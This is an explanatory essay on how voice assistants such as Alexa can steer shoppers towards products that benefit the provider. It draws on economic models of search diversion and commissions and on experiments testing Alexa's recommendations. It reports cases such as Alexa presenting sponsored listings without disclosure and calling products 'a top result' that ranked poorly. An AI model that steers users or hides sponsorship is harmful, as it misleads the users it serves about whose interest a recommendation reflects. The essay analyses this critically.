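# What the smart speaker era reveals about conflicts of interest between AI assistants' providers and their users

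## What is a conflict of interest between an assistant's provider and its user?

A smart speaker is a household loudspeaker with a microphone and a voice assistant. The assistant is software, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri, that answers and acts on spoken requests. Amazon launched its first smart speaker, the Echo, in 2014. People use these devices to play music, set timers, check the weather and, less often, buy things. The assistant's provider, the company that builds and runs it, decides how the software turns a request into a result. Often that company also sells music, goods or advertising.

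A conflict of interest exists when the choice that is best for the user is not the one that pays the provider most. It does not imply that anyone has behaved badly. A financial adviser who earns commission on some funds has a conflict of interest even with clients who get excellent advice. Amazon's position is more complicated. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs the marketplace, sells on it as a retailer, makes some of the products, stores and ships goods for other sellers, and auctions advertising space to them. When a user asks for batteries, the amount Amazon earns depends on which pack its software picks and who sells it.

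### From wake word to shopping cart

Suppose someone says, "Alexa, buy batteries." Until then, the speaker only checks sounds against the acoustic pattern of its wake word, here "Alexa", and according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, it stores and sends no audio before it finds a match. The speaker then streams the recording to Amazon's servers, where software checks the wake word again and transcribes the recording. The older Alexa next matched the words to an "intent", a preset type of request such as checking the weather, and passed it to the program registered to handle it. Salesforce's *Get Started with Alexa* describes this routing for developers.

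The provider has little room to favour itself until the software has to choose one of the many products that "batteries" could mean. Steiner reported in *Amazon Echo Adds Shopping Commands and Product Suggestions* that the early Echo first checked the customer's order history. If it found nothing there, or the item was out of stock, it could suggest something from Amazon's Choice, a label for products that Amazon describes as highly rated, well priced and eligible for Prime shipping. Failing that, it added "batteries" to a shopping list. An Amazon spokesperson said at the time that manufacturers would not pay for the label.

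In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) played 1,000 shopping requests to an Echo Dot connected to Amazon's Indian marketplace and recorded the replies. For a twelve-pack of AAA batteries, the reply named a single product, a Duracell pack at 550 rupees, and introduced it as "a top result". The pack was already in the customer's cart, and the customer could buy it by saying "order it now". Of the 1,000 requests, 662 produced an item labelled Amazon's Choice and 251 produced one labelled "a top result".

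The customer had specified the type of battery and the number. By the time the customer heard the price, Amazon's software had chosen the brand, and also the seller, since several merchants can offer the same pack. The reply left the seller's details to the cart, and left out every pack that had lost. Nor does "a top result" reveal much: a shopper cannot tell from the phrase which list the product topped or by how much. (The researchers ran the same searches on Amazon's website and often got a different product in first place.)

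The user can then buy the suggested product with very little effort. Alexa accepts spoken orders unless the owner turns voice purchasing off, and it uses the card and address already on the account. The owner can also require a spoken code for each order.

### Why speech pushes towards a single answer

Screens also influence choices, since shoppers click most on whatever is at the top of a page, but a list leaves the alternatives in view. Potthast (2020), in *The Dilemma of the Direct Answer*, pointed out that voice systems usually do not even indicate that other answers exist. Potthast described this as a tradeoff in which the user gets a fast, convenient answer but risks an error and has fewer possibilities to weigh.

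The reason for that trade is memory. A diner who hears a waiter recite the specials has half forgotten the first dish by the end, whereas a printed menu stays on the table. Munz makes this comparison in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, which reports experiments on listening and reading with more than 4,000 participants. Listeners forget facts that mean something only by comparison, such as the number of entries in a dictionary, rather than facts that are easy to judge alone, such as "brand new". In one experiment, people reordering snack bars learned that their usual product was unavailable and were offered a plainly better one, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher reviews. Most readers accepted the substitute, but listeners were significantly less likely to.

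Few customers could use a spoken list of ten batteries, so shortening the list to one is a sensible design even for a company with nothing to sell. It also gives that company a great deal of influence. Fifteen experiments in Munz and Morwitz's *Not-so Easy Listening* found that people shopping by voice took the recommended item more often than people who saw the same options in writing, but also put off choosing more often. A spoken recommendation seems to sway the people who go ahead with a purchase and lead some others not to buy at all.

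Shoppers using a voice assistant may buy a product simply because it is offered first. In Mari and Algesheimer's *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping*, 180 students in Zurich bought a pack of four AA batteries through an Alexa application that imitated Amazon's shopping dialogue. It offered one brand at a time, in random order from a set of 35, and moved to the next if the student said no. Every pack had the same description, and prices were assigned at random from 4.95 to 6.95 Swiss francs. Sixty per cent of the students bought the first brand they heard, and 83% stopped within the first three. Even among those who had just read a report disparaging voice assistants as shopping helpers, 47% took the first offer.

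Chance alone decided which brand came first, so the first brand's merits cannot explain its success. The experiment is weaker evidence of harm. The packs differed only in brand and price, so a student who accepted the first one overpaid by a franc on average and by two at most, which is a reasonable amount to pay to finish sooner. Two thirds of the students had never used a home voice assistant before, and none had come intending to buy batteries.

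### How the companies expected to earn their money

Amazon followed the razor-and-blades model, selling the device for little and earning on what the customer bought afterwards. "We don't have to make money when we sell you the device," its head of devices, Dave Limp, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019. Amazon would make its money when people used the device. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a *Journal* report from July 2024, describes the internal measure behind this confidence. The measure, called "downstream impact", credited a device with part of what its buyers later spent elsewhere at Amazon. This made sense for the Kindle e-reader, because people who buy a Kindle go on to buy e-books. The link was looser for the Echo, and the accounting made it look stronger than it was. When a household bought an Echo and a Fire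 TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, both device teams could claim a share of the same subscription.

Google's and Apple's plans are less well documented, so one has to infer them from the rest of each business. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising. It also priced its speakers very low, and according to The Next Web's *Alexa isn't the shopping behemoth Amazon hoped it would be* (2018), both Google and Amazon had promoted voice shopping as the future. Apple earns most of its revenue from hardware. It charged $349 for its HomePod speaker at its 2018 launch and built it around its own music subscription, so it could profit both from the sale and from keeping customers on Apple products.

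Amazon mostly did not earn that later income. According to the internal documents behind the *Journal*'s report, its devices business lost more than $5 billion in 2018, more than $6 billion in 2019, and more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. Those totals include Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells as well as Echos, so they are not the losses of Alexa alone. In November 2022, Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* relayed that forecast from a *Business Insider* report, which also put the first-quarter loss at $3 billion for a unit that included Prime Video. Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* noted that autumn that Google Assistant and Siri were reportedly struggling too, but it gave no comparable figures.

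People liked the speakers well enough, but they used them for alarms and weather forecasts rather than shopping. In August 2018 The Information reported that about 2% of Alexa device owners had bought anything by voice so far that year, citing two people briefed on Amazon's internal numbers. Of those who tried, 90% did not try again, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but offered no others.

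Surveys had found much higher figures. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest 'voice-commerce' virtually nonexistent* compared the 2% with two polls from 2017. In one, by NPR and Edison Research, 57% of smart speaker owners said they had ordered something with the device, while the other found 19%. In 2024 Amazon said that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, since "ever" covers more than "this year" and "shopping" can include adding milk to a list or tracking a parcel. There is less disagreement about the money. Former members of the Alexa shopping team told the *Journal* that voice orders contributed no meaningful revenue.

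Even if Amazon had skewed every spoken battery order, it would thus have shifted rather little money. Low use kept the possible harm small but did not remove the conflict of interest. The losses made the conflict worse, because Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, pressed the device teams to find income. One option was advertising through the speakers, which Amazon limited because it annoyed users.

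### Steering, defaults and three separate conflicts

Steering means moving a user towards an option because it benefits the provider. An assistant steers if it suggests a battery brand that pays for promotion when another would suit the user better. Self-preferencing is narrower and means that a platform treats its own products or services better than rivals' on that platform. Amazon would be self-preferencing if it ranked its own batteries above equally good Duracells because they were its own. A house brand, or private label, is a product line owned by the retailer that sells it, such as Amazon Basics. A default is the option that takes effect when the user makes no choice, such as voice purchasing on Alexa, which stays on until somebody turns it off.

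A house brand in first place does not prove self-preferencing. In the 2022 experiment, a request for a hiking backpack returned an AmazonBasics model as Amazon's Choice, and that may have been a good backpack. In their later antitrust paper, Dash and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell whether shoppers like the platform's products on their merits or because its design taught them to, and often no neutral design exists for comparison.

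The battery order is a conflict over which product the assistant chooses. Smart speakers raised two other conflicts, and the European Commission's *Final report* (2022) on connected consumer devices documents complaints about both. More than 200 makers of devices, assistants and services answered the Commission's questions, and many of them depended on Amazon, Google or Apple or competed with them. Their answers are allegations from interested parties, and the report did not find that anyone had broken the law.

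One of these conflicts concerns which assistant or service is the default. When someone asks for jazz without naming a music service, the assistant uses a default service, which its provider may own. The Commission found that companies pre-installed services, set them as defaults or gave them prominent placement. Respondents alleged that the leading providers often favored their own services in this way. They also complained that those providers tried to keep rival assistants off the same device, or to prevent concurrency, in which two assistants listen at the same time. The user may be content with the default, and the Commission granted that defaults are convenient, but the company setting it has a reason to choose its own service regardless of the listener's taste.

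The other conflict concerns how the provider uses what the user says. In Amazon's own example, a customer who asks Alexa to order paper towels or for recipe ideas may later see or hear ads for cleaning products or cooking utensils. Customers can opt out of interest-based ads, but they will still get other ads. Device makers told the Commission that assistants were central to data collection and that their providers could use this advantage in related markets. In 2022, respondents still described advertising based on such data as undeveloped.

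An assistant can have one of these conflicts without the others. It could always find the best batteries but play music only from its provider's own service, or have neutral defaults but use kitchen conversations to build advertising profiles. A remedy for one conflict may therefore leave the others in place.

### From voice assistant to agent

The older assistants sorted requests into types that developers had prepared, and requests outside those types mostly failed. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can handle wording that nobody anticipated and keep track of a conversation. On Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's assistant, a customer can ask for running shoes and then ask how they compare with another brand, according to Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*. Customers are then less limited to a single answer, at least if they think to ask.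 Such an assistant is an agent because it also carries out tasks, such as buying. Amazon lets customers set a price at which its assistant will buy an item, and its Buy for Me feature completes eligible purchases from other retailers with the customer's card.

Customers who delegate shopping this way hand over different amounts of the decision. A customer who asks for a particular sunscreen once it drops to $10 has already chosen the product, but one who asks for healthy children's snacks to be added to the cart every month leaves the choice to the software and sees the result only at checkout.

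The main steps from the first Echo to these agents were:

- 2014: Amazon launches the Echo with Alexa. Google follows with the Google Home speaker in 2016 and Apple with the HomePod in 2018.
- August 2018: The Information reports that about 2% of Alexa device owners have bought something by voice that year.
- November 2022: Amazon begins cutting roughly 10,000 jobs, including positions in its devices business.
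- February 2024: Amazon introduces Rufus, a shopping chatbot built on language models, as Chain Store Age recounts.
- February 2025: Amazon announces Alexa+.
- February 2026: Alexa+ becomes free for Prime members, according to PPC Land (2026).
- 13 May 2026: Amazon merges Rufus with Alexa+ as Alexa for Shopping, available to US customers in its app, on its website and on Echo Show speakers, which have screens. What a customer tells an Echo now informs what the shop suggests, and purchases in the shop inform Alexa's answers at home.

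## When does a provider gain by steering its users?

A provider that earns more on one pack of batteries than on another does not automatically gain by recommending it. Some customers will realise what has happened and take their business elsewhere, and a customer is usually worth far more than an order. A simple inequality weighs one against the other. Steering pays on a given order when

Δm > q × V

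The extra margin, Δm, is the provider's profit on the product it favours minus its profit on the one that suits the user best. The user notices the steering and leaves because of it with probability q, and the provider then loses V, the future profit it would have made from that user.

Suppose a provider earns $4.00 on a house-brand pack and $1.50 on a rival's pack that the customer would have preferred. Steering the customer to the house brand earns the provider an extra $2.50. If the customer is worth $150 to the provider, steering is profitable as long as q, the chance that a steered order loses the customer, is below 2.50/150. That is about 1.7%, or one lost customer for every 60 steered orders.

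The inequality has no term for harm to the customer. That harm affects the provider only through q, because people are more likely to notice and mind a bad recommendation than a slightly inferior one. A provider that followed the rule would therefore steer customers when the house brand is almost as good as the alternative and hardly anyone could tell the difference, and would leave the clear cases alone. No single customer would have much to complain about, but the orders might add up to a lot of money.

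The provider's loss when a customer leaves depends on what the customer stops using. Most of the Alexa owners who tried buying by voice reportedly did not try again, but if they went back to ordering on Amazon's website, Amazon kept most of their business. In the example, a customer who stops using the speaker but keeps shopping with the provider might cost it $10 instead of $150, and steering would then be profitable at any q below 25%. A customer annoyed enough to cancel a Prime membership would cost Amazon much more.

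### How the odds change

The value of q is the chance that a user notices multiplied by the chance that a user who has noticed leaves. The table, whose figures are also invented, varies both chances and V while holding the extra margin at $2.50.

| Situation | Notices | Leaves after noticing | q | V | Expected loss (q × V) | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List on a screen | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | $150 | $3.75 | No |
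| Single spoken answer | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | $150 | $0.75 | Yes |
| Spoken answer, easy switching | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | $150 | $3.00 | No |
| Spoken answer, paid subscription | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | $550 | $2.75 | No |
| Agent buys unseen, paid subscription | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | $550 | $0.55 | Yes |

Speech makes steering profitable because a shopper who hears about only one pack has nothing to compare it with. Easy switching can make steering unprofitable again, but only if enough shoppers notice it. If only 1% noticed and all of them left, the provider's expected loss would be $1.50, and steering would still be profitable.

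The subscription adds $400 of future fees to what the provider stands to lose, which is barely enough to deter it from steering. But subscriptions also keep people who would otherwise leave, because they have paid for the year or never get round to cancelling. If the chance of leaving halves to 5%, the expected loss falls to about $1.38. A subscription can therefore either discourage steering or encourage it.

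With the agent, the customer sees only a parcel and perhaps a line on a card statement. At a q of 0.1%, the provider earns more by being honest only if the customer is worth more than $2,500. People who delegate a lot of shopping may well be worth that much, so the case is less one-sided than it looks in the table.

The reasoning so far assumes that customers find out one at a time. A newspaper or research group could inform everyone at once, but even that may not be enough to deter steering. Suppose the provider steers 20 orders a year for each customer, earning an extra $50 per customer. Even if exposure at the end of the year were certain, steering would have been profitable unless a third of the customers left. If fewer would leave, fines or an order to stop steering would also be needed to deter the provider.

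### Users who expect bad advice

The customers in this example trust the assistant until they catch it misleading them. Economists who study intermediaries, the companies that stand between buyers and sellers, often assume that customers are warier. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien 2007, published in 2011) assumes that consumers know how accurate the recommendations are before deciding whether to use them.

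In Hagiu and Jullien's model, one intermediary gives access to two stores. Every consumer likes one store better but cannot tell in advance which, and each visit takes time and effort. The intermediary knows which store each consumer prefers and chooses how often to send people there first. Those it misdirects shop at the wrong store and then go on to the right one, so the intermediary earns money on two visits instead of one. Hagiu and Jullien call this diverting search. But as the recommendations get worse, people who find visits especially tiresome stop using the intermediary.

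Starting from perfect accuracy, a little diversion pays when

r₁ / r₂ < [F(h) − F(l)] / [(h − l) × f(h)]

The intermediary earns r₁ from a visit to the preferred store and r₂ from a visit to the other, while the consumer gets benefits worth h and l from those visits. F(x) is the share of consumers for whom a visit costs x or less, and f(h) measures how many are on the verge of giving up. The top of the fraction therefore counts the people who will put up with an extra visit, and the bottom reflects how many will go. If consumers' visiting costs are evenly spread, the right-hand side equals 1, and the intermediary diverts people whenever the store they like less earns it more. It then goes as far as it can, to recommendations no better than a coin toss. (It cannot do worse than that, because consumers would simply go to the store it had not recommended.)

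As in the battery example, the trade-off is between extra revenue and lost customers, but here the customers stay away from the start. In the model, all the shoppers who do come eventually reach the right store. Somebody who hears about one pack and says "order it now" doesn't go on to find the right one, so the model probably understates how much a single spoken answer can harm the user.

If consumers cannot observe how accurately the intermediary directs them, it has a reason to divert them more once they have arrived. Sensible consumers foresee this, and accuracy cannot stay better than a coin toss. An honest provider that cannot prove its honesty loses customers along with the dishonest ones, so in the model the intermediary itself wants to commit publicly to a level of accuracy.

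Hagiu and Jullien also let the intermediary charge for access. It then loses a fee with each visitor who leaves, so under fairly general conditions it diverts less, though it usually still diverts some. The only case in their model in which they could eliminate diversion was an intermediary that controlled all access to the stores, charged a fee and also paid consumers to make the second visit. The abstract of their follow-up paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, likewise reports that platforms that charge their users have weaker incentives to divert them.

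### Sellers who pay for first place

A provider can gain by steering users towards products it does not own. Armstrong and Zhou (2011) argue in *Paying for prominence* that when sellers pay commission to a salesman, he promotes whichever product pays him most and steers uninformed consumers towards the more expensive one. A higher price makes each extra sale worth more to the seller and leaves more money to pay commission.

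They contrast this with a price comparison website, where shoppers look at the cheapest products first. Prices there are lower when searching is harder, because a seller then gains more from being looked at first. This result is rather hopeful for voice shopping. Hearing a second and third option is tedious, which makes a sponsored first place valuable. If the assistant instead gave first place to the cheapest suitable pack, the same tedium would push sellers to cut prices.

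Teh and Wright (2022) model an intermediary that weighs both price and commission, as an assistant might. They find that steering still raises commissions and consumer prices. Prices also rise as more sellers compete, the reverse of the usual relationship. Consumers gain from using such an intermediary only if searching on their own would take enough effort.

How far will an adviser bend for a commission? Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, give an exact answer for an adviser who recommends one of two products, A and B. The adviser has private information about which suits the customer, and loses an amount w whenever the customer ends up with the wrong one. That loss might be a fine, future business or a professional's discomfort at having served someone badly. If A pays commission a and B pays b, the adviser recommends A whenever the probability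 that A is the better match is at least

1/2 − (a − b) / 2w

With equal commissions, the threshold is one half. With the $2.50 from the battery example and a w of $5, equivalent to a 3.3% risk of losing a $150 customer, the threshold drops to 25%. The adviser then recommends the house brand even when the rival's pack is three times as likely to suit the customer. Once w falls to $2.50, the adviser always recommends the house brand.

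In this model, large commissions do not distort advice if both sellers pay the same, as sellers with equal costs end up doing. That is an argument for letting sponsors compete, but it applies less neatly to a house brand, where the provider pays itself. The rival could close the gap by paying $2.50 a pack for promotion, but if Teh and Wright are right, shoppers would bear much of that cost.

### When the favoured product is a good one

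Suppose the two packs last equally long, and the house brand sells for $8 and the rival's for $10. The provider may still earn more on its own pack because it has no brand owner to pay. A customer whom the assistant steers towards the house brand saves $2, and is worse off only if the rival's pack had some advantage worth more than $2 to them. This kind of bias does little harm, and many customers would welcome it.

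But the provider also sets the price of its house brand, and once enough people accept whatever the assistant offers, it can charge more than $8. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) works out when a favoured seller will raise its price in this way. In the model, two sellers compete, and an intermediary owns one of them. Some consumers know what they want, while the rest follow the intermediary's advice. The intermediary sends its own seller some consumers who would have been slightly happier with the other one.

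The effect of steering on consumers depends on how the sellers compete. If they compete mainly on price, anything that makes the customer better off lowers the profit per sale, and de Cornière and Taylor call the payoffs "conflicting". A favoured seller with a captive audience then charges more, so consumers are hurt both by the higher price and by being steered to a product that suits them less well. Payoffs are "congruent" if a better product also earns more per customer, as with a free map service funded by advertising. The favoured seller then invests more in quality because it can spread the cost over a larger audience. Consumers can end up better off if quality is cheap to improve and the products are similar enough that a poor match does little harm.

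Steering users towards the provider's own batteries looks like a clear conflict of interest. With music services and maps, the interests of providers and users are closer to being aligned, at least where the services are free, so bias towards a provider's own map may be less worrying.

In Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou's *Prominence and consumer search*, by contrast, the seller that everyone looks at first charges less than its rivals when all are of equal quality. Despite the lower price, giving one seller the first position typically leaves consumers worse off overall. Consumers gain when quality varies and the best seller comes first, and that seller also has the most to gain from the position. Shoppers in this model can go on to other products after inspecting the first, whereas de Cornière and Taylor's uninformed consumers take the advice they get. Someone who leaves an agent to do the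 buying is more like de Cornière and Taylor's consumers.

Most of these models concern which product a person buys, but an assistant can also encourage someone to buy when they should buy nothing. Inderst and Ottaviani set this aside by assuming that the adviser always prefers a sale. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) studies a monopolist that recommends its own product to people with different tastes, who can judge it only by using it. The paper derives conditions under which the monopolist's personalised recommendations reduce welfare. Because the model has no rival product, comparing the recommended item with alternatives would not reveal the problem. An agent that reorders children's snacks every month could do harm in the same way if it never mentioned that the household already had enough.

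### What disclosure can correct

Telling customers about commissions should help them, and in Inderst and Ottaviani's model it reduces the commissions sellers pay. When customers know that a seller pays the adviser more, they find the recommendation less convincing, so the seller has to lower its price. If the commission is hidden, the seller can buy the recommendation without lowering its price.

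Lowering commissions through disclosure can make advice better or worse, depending on how much the adviser cares about suitability. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission than its rival. Disclosure cuts that commission by more than the rival's, so the low-cost seller loses market share. This makes matters worse if the adviser cared a lot about suitability, because the low-cost seller was already selling too little, but it helps if the adviser cared little and that seller was selling too much. An AI agent whose mistakes nobody notices resembles the adviser who cares little, so the case for disclosure in AI shopping is stronger than the paper's general scepticism might suggest.

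"Better" here means that the total value of the trade is higher. Customers gain nothing under either regime, because sellers in this model charge them exactly what the recommended product is worth to them on average. Inderst and Ottaviani also assume that customers draw the right conclusion from a disclosed commission and that sellers have no other way to reward the adviser. They acknowledge that real sellers have other ways, such as training courses at expensive resorts.

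People do not reliably draw the right conclusion from disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a review of the evidence on disclosure, describes a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was high. Those advisers exaggerated, and disclosing their incentive made the problem worse. The review also cites work by Chen and colleagues on American states that publish payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who received less than $100 but rose for those who received more, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which disclosure shrinks every commission.

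De Cornière and Taylor are more optimistic about disclosure when products compete on price. In their model, an intermediary biases its advice as far as it can if consumers are unaware of the bias. Disclosure forces it to reduce the bias, because consumers who knew that the advice was worthless would buy from the other seller. Some bias remains, since consumers will tolerate a little in return for a useful match. With congruent payoffs, disclosure may change nothing, because the favoured product really is better and consumers do well to follow the advice. In both cases, disclosure means revealing how large the bias is, which a notice that the provider "may earn a commission" does not do.

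### What competition can correct

Whether competition between assistants reduces steering depends on whom they compete for. Hagiu and Jullien describe two extremes. If sellers are available through every intermediary and each consumer uses only one, the intermediaries compete for consumers and stop steering them. If each seller deals with a single intermediary while consumers use several, the intermediaries compete for sellers, and recommendations can become less accurate than a monopolist's.

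Smart speakers seem closer to the favourable extreme, since a household with an Echo in the kitchen will mostly ask the Echo. But that competition takes place largely when people choose a speaker, before they have heard its recommendations. Consumers in the model can see how accurate each intermediary is, while buyers who cannot will choose on price or sound quality instead. Having another shop a click away doesn't help much either. *Can Prominence Matter even in an Almost Frictionless Market?* (Rhodes, 2011) shows that a prominent retailer can earn significantly more than its rivals even when searching and comparing take almost no effort.

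Regulators could instead require the intermediary to treat sellers equally. Streetmap, a British map site, argued in court that Google should choose at random which company's map to show. De Cornière and Taylor test a version of this rule that sends half of the consumers who rely on advice to each seller. The rule removes the mismatches, but it leaves sellers little reason to please those consumers, whose business is now guaranteed. Both sellers offer worse deals, and consumers as a whole lose, whether the payoffs are conflicting or congruent. A duty to give objective advice, like the one many financial advisers have, works better because sellers must still earn the recommendation. It always helps consumers when payoffs conflict, provided somebody can check that the intermediary complies.

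Breaking up the company does not end the bias either. Once the intermediary no longer owns a seller, it sells its recommendation, and in equilibrium the same seller wins every time. That seller must now give the intermediary part of its margin. For goods that compete on price, such as batteries, this reduces the seller's gain from a high price, so it offers a better deal and consumers are better off than before the break-up. But for free services that compete on quality, the payment reduces the return on improving the product, and consumers are worse off.

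## Did Alexa steer shoppers towards Amazon's own products?

The claim that Alexa pushes Amazon's house brands goes back to two tests from 2017. L2, a research firm owned by Gartner, ordered more than 450 products through an Echo. According to RetailWire's *Alexa steers customers to products offering Prime deliveries* (2017), Alexa usually answered keyword requests by suggesting something Prime members could receive within two days, which favours fast delivery regardless of who makes the product.

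Amazon could profit from favouring Prime products, since other sellers pay it to store and ship their goods. But much of what people buy on Amazon qualifies for Prime anyway. For *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay had frequent Amazon shoppers choose household products on the website in 2023, and about three quarters of their choices were eligible for Prime. If the share was similar in 2017, an assistant with no preference for Prime could have given L2 much the same result. L2 later went further, saying that Alexa's suggestion "often ends up being Amazon's own brand", as RetailWire's *Brands see voice ordering as more opportunity than threat* paraphrased it. But "often" here could mean one answer in six or one in two.

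The other claim came from Suzanne Tager, a senior director at the consultancy Bain & Company. Axios reported her as saying that Alexa devices steer customers towards Amazon's private-label products and things they have bought before. The figures are in a newsletter for retailers, *Dreaming of an Amazon Christmas?* (Cheris, Rigby and Tager, 2017). On 31 October 2017, Bain asked Echo devices for products without naming a brand. Alexa typically offered two products. Nearly 55% of its first suggestions were Amazon's Choice products, and when there was no such product, it offered the first unsponsored result from the website. In categories where Amazon had a private-label product, Alexa recommended it 17% of the time.

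Bain compared this 17% with the 2% of units that house brands contributed to Amazon's own retail sales, and concluded that Amazon favoured them in voice shopping. But the 17% covers only categories with a house brand, whereas the 2% covers everything Amazon sold as a retailer, including categories with no house brand. House brands can have a much higher share in categories where they are available, even without Alexa's help. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, they made up 2.5% of everything the shoppers had previously ordered from Amazon, but about 9% of what the shoppers chose on a screen in categories with many house-brand products.

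Bain's newsletter also includes a better baseline: on Amazon's website, house brands filled 11% of the first page of results in categories where Amazon had them, and at least 25% for AA batteries. Compared with that 11%, Alexa's 17% still suggests a tilt towards house brands, but a much smaller one. Even this smaller tilt depends on what Bain counted, because its chart describes the 17% as cases in which the "first or second result" was a house brand. Two products drawn at random from a page with 11% house brands would include at least one of them about 21% of the time (1 − 0.89²). If the 17% covers both results, Alexa suggested house brands slightly less often than chance. The newsletter does not give the number of orders, and Alexa did not always make a second suggestion, so the comparison cannot show whether Alexa favoured house brands.

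A less well-known result from the same test is harder to dismiss. In about 5% of first suggestions, Alexa left out the usual words about Amazon's Choice or a top result and began with the brand and description. Bain found that Alexa did this for listings marked "sponsored" on the website, without telling the listener that they were sponsored. This is compatible with Amazon's assurance that manufacturers would not pay for the Amazon's Choice label, because these suggestions did not carry it. The problem is the missing sponsorship notice, so no comparison with a sales share is needed. If Bain's observation was right, the clearest sign of steering in 2017 involved other companies' products.

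### A thousand requests in India

A better test is to make the same request to Alexa and the website at the same time, as Dash and colleagues did for each of their 1,000 requests. Their software turned a search phrase into speech, played it to the Echo Dot and immediately entered the phrase on Amazon's Indian website. Both searches used the same Prime account, internet connection and delivery address. They then checked where the product in Alexa's cart ranked in the website's results, excluding advertisements.

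For only 32% of the requests, Alexa chose the product ranked first on Amazon's website. This share varied with the reason Alexa gave for its choice.

| Reason Alexa gave | Requests | First on the website | Outside the website's top five | Not on the first page at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazon's Choice" | 662 | 39% | 26% | 8% |
| "A top result" | 251 | 19% | 52% | 26% |

(For the remaining 87 requests, Alexa gave other reasons, such as "the best selling option", or none of the familiar ones.)

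The Amazon's Choice products partly matched their description. All 662 had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Most of the 100 people in an accompanying survey took "well-priced" to mean among the five cheapest on the page, and only 23% of the products met that standard. This standard is strict, since the cheapest headphones on a page are seldom the best value.

The phrase "a top result" is harder to defend. Of the survey's respondents, 62% took it to mean the first result and another 33% one of the first five. Yet in 66 of the 251 cases, the product did not appear on the website's first page. Alexa may have drawn on a different ranking in which these products did come near the top, but the shopper had no way of knowing that. The mismatch with the website also persisted. When Dash and colleagues repeated 100 of the requests 14 times over two weeks, Alexa's choice matched the website's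 first product 35% of the time.

To put a number on what a seller gains when Alexa picks its product, the researchers imagined a shopper reading down the page. The shopper clicks on each product with a probability of 0.35 and otherwise moves on to the next. A product's exposure on the website is then the chance that the shopper gets as far as that product, and its exposure on the speaker is 1 if Alexa picks it. For a product in position r on the website, the difference is

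exposure gap = 1 − 0.65ʳ⁻¹

A shopper reaches the fourth-ranked product only after passing over three others, which happens with a probability of 0.65³, or about 0.27. If Alexa puts that product in the cart, the gap is 1 − 0.27, or 0.73. The gap is 0.35 for the second product and 0.88 for the sixth, after which it barely changes from one position to the next. The average over all 1,000 requests was 0.52. Since the 32% of requests on which Alexa and the website agreed count as zero, the others must average about 0.76, slightly more than the gap for a fourth-ranked product.

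The measure understates how much power a single spoken answer has. It gives a gap of zero when Alexa picks the website's first product, even though the researchers assume that only 35% of shoppers on the website click on that product, while a listener hears of no other. The measure captures whether Alexa promotes a different product from the website, but not the advantage that speech gives to any product that comes first.

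Alexa's choice could differ from the website's first product without being worse, so Dash and colleagues also asked people which they preferred. They took 30 requests for which the two products differed and showed each of 100 respondents ten of the pairs, with titles, prices, average ratings and numbers of ratings. People preferred the website's first product in 73% of the 1,000 comparisons. They tended to cite a well-known brand, a larger number of reviews or, between similar products, a lower price. For two of the 30 requests, a clear majority preferred Alexa's product.

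The 73% applies only to cases where Alexa's choice differed from the website's first product. If the 30 requests were typical, people would have preferred the website's first product in about half of all cases (0.68 × 0.73), and in the other half Alexa's choice would have been the same product or one they liked better. The survey also left out delivery times, which count towards the Amazon's Choice label and might matter to Prime members.

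The experiment does not show whether Alexa favoured Amazon's own products. Dash and colleagues do not report what share of Alexa's choices were house brands, and they leave private labels to future work. Alexa could have produced the same 68% by passing over house brands in favour of rivals. A misheard word, or a rule that prefers products ready to ship, would also have produced some disagreement.

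The baseline is also a problem because it is Amazon's own ranking. If the website gave house brands an unfair lead and Alexa followed that ranking exactly, the exposure gap would be zero. All the requests also came from one account in one country. The experiment therefore shows that Alexa often departed from the website's ranking without giving a reason that shoppers would understand, and that they mostly disliked the result. Showing that Alexa steered shoppers towards house brands would require comparing how often a house brand displaced a higher-ranked rival with how often the reverse happened.

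### What a house brand gains from being first

Researchers cannot make Alexa recommend Amazon Basics, but they can build an imitation that does. In the experiment with 180 students in Zurich, the battery brand offered first was random. *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants* (Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 484 participants used a similar Alexa application, but the researchers chose the first offer. Half the participants heard Amazon Basics first and half heard Duracell. Within each half, the opening price was 4.95 Swiss francs for some and 6.95 for the others. Participants who declined the first offer heard further offers in random order, as in the earlier experiment.

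Half of all participants took the first offer. Duracell was bought by 61% of those who heard it first, and Amazon Basics by 54% of those who heard it first. Duracell's fame gave it a small advantage, but the order of the offers mattered far more. Although fewer than half of the participants had heard of Amazon Basics, a retailer could still sell it to most of them by mentioning it first.

The first price also affected what people paid. Participants who were first offered the expensive pack were more likely to choose an expensive one. On average, people paid 5.92 francs if the first offer was Amazon Basics and 5.81 francs if it was Duracell. Mari and colleagues point out that the retailer took in 0.11 francs more per sale by putting its own brand first. That is less than 2% of the price, and the retailer's profit would depend mainly on what each pack cost it to supply.

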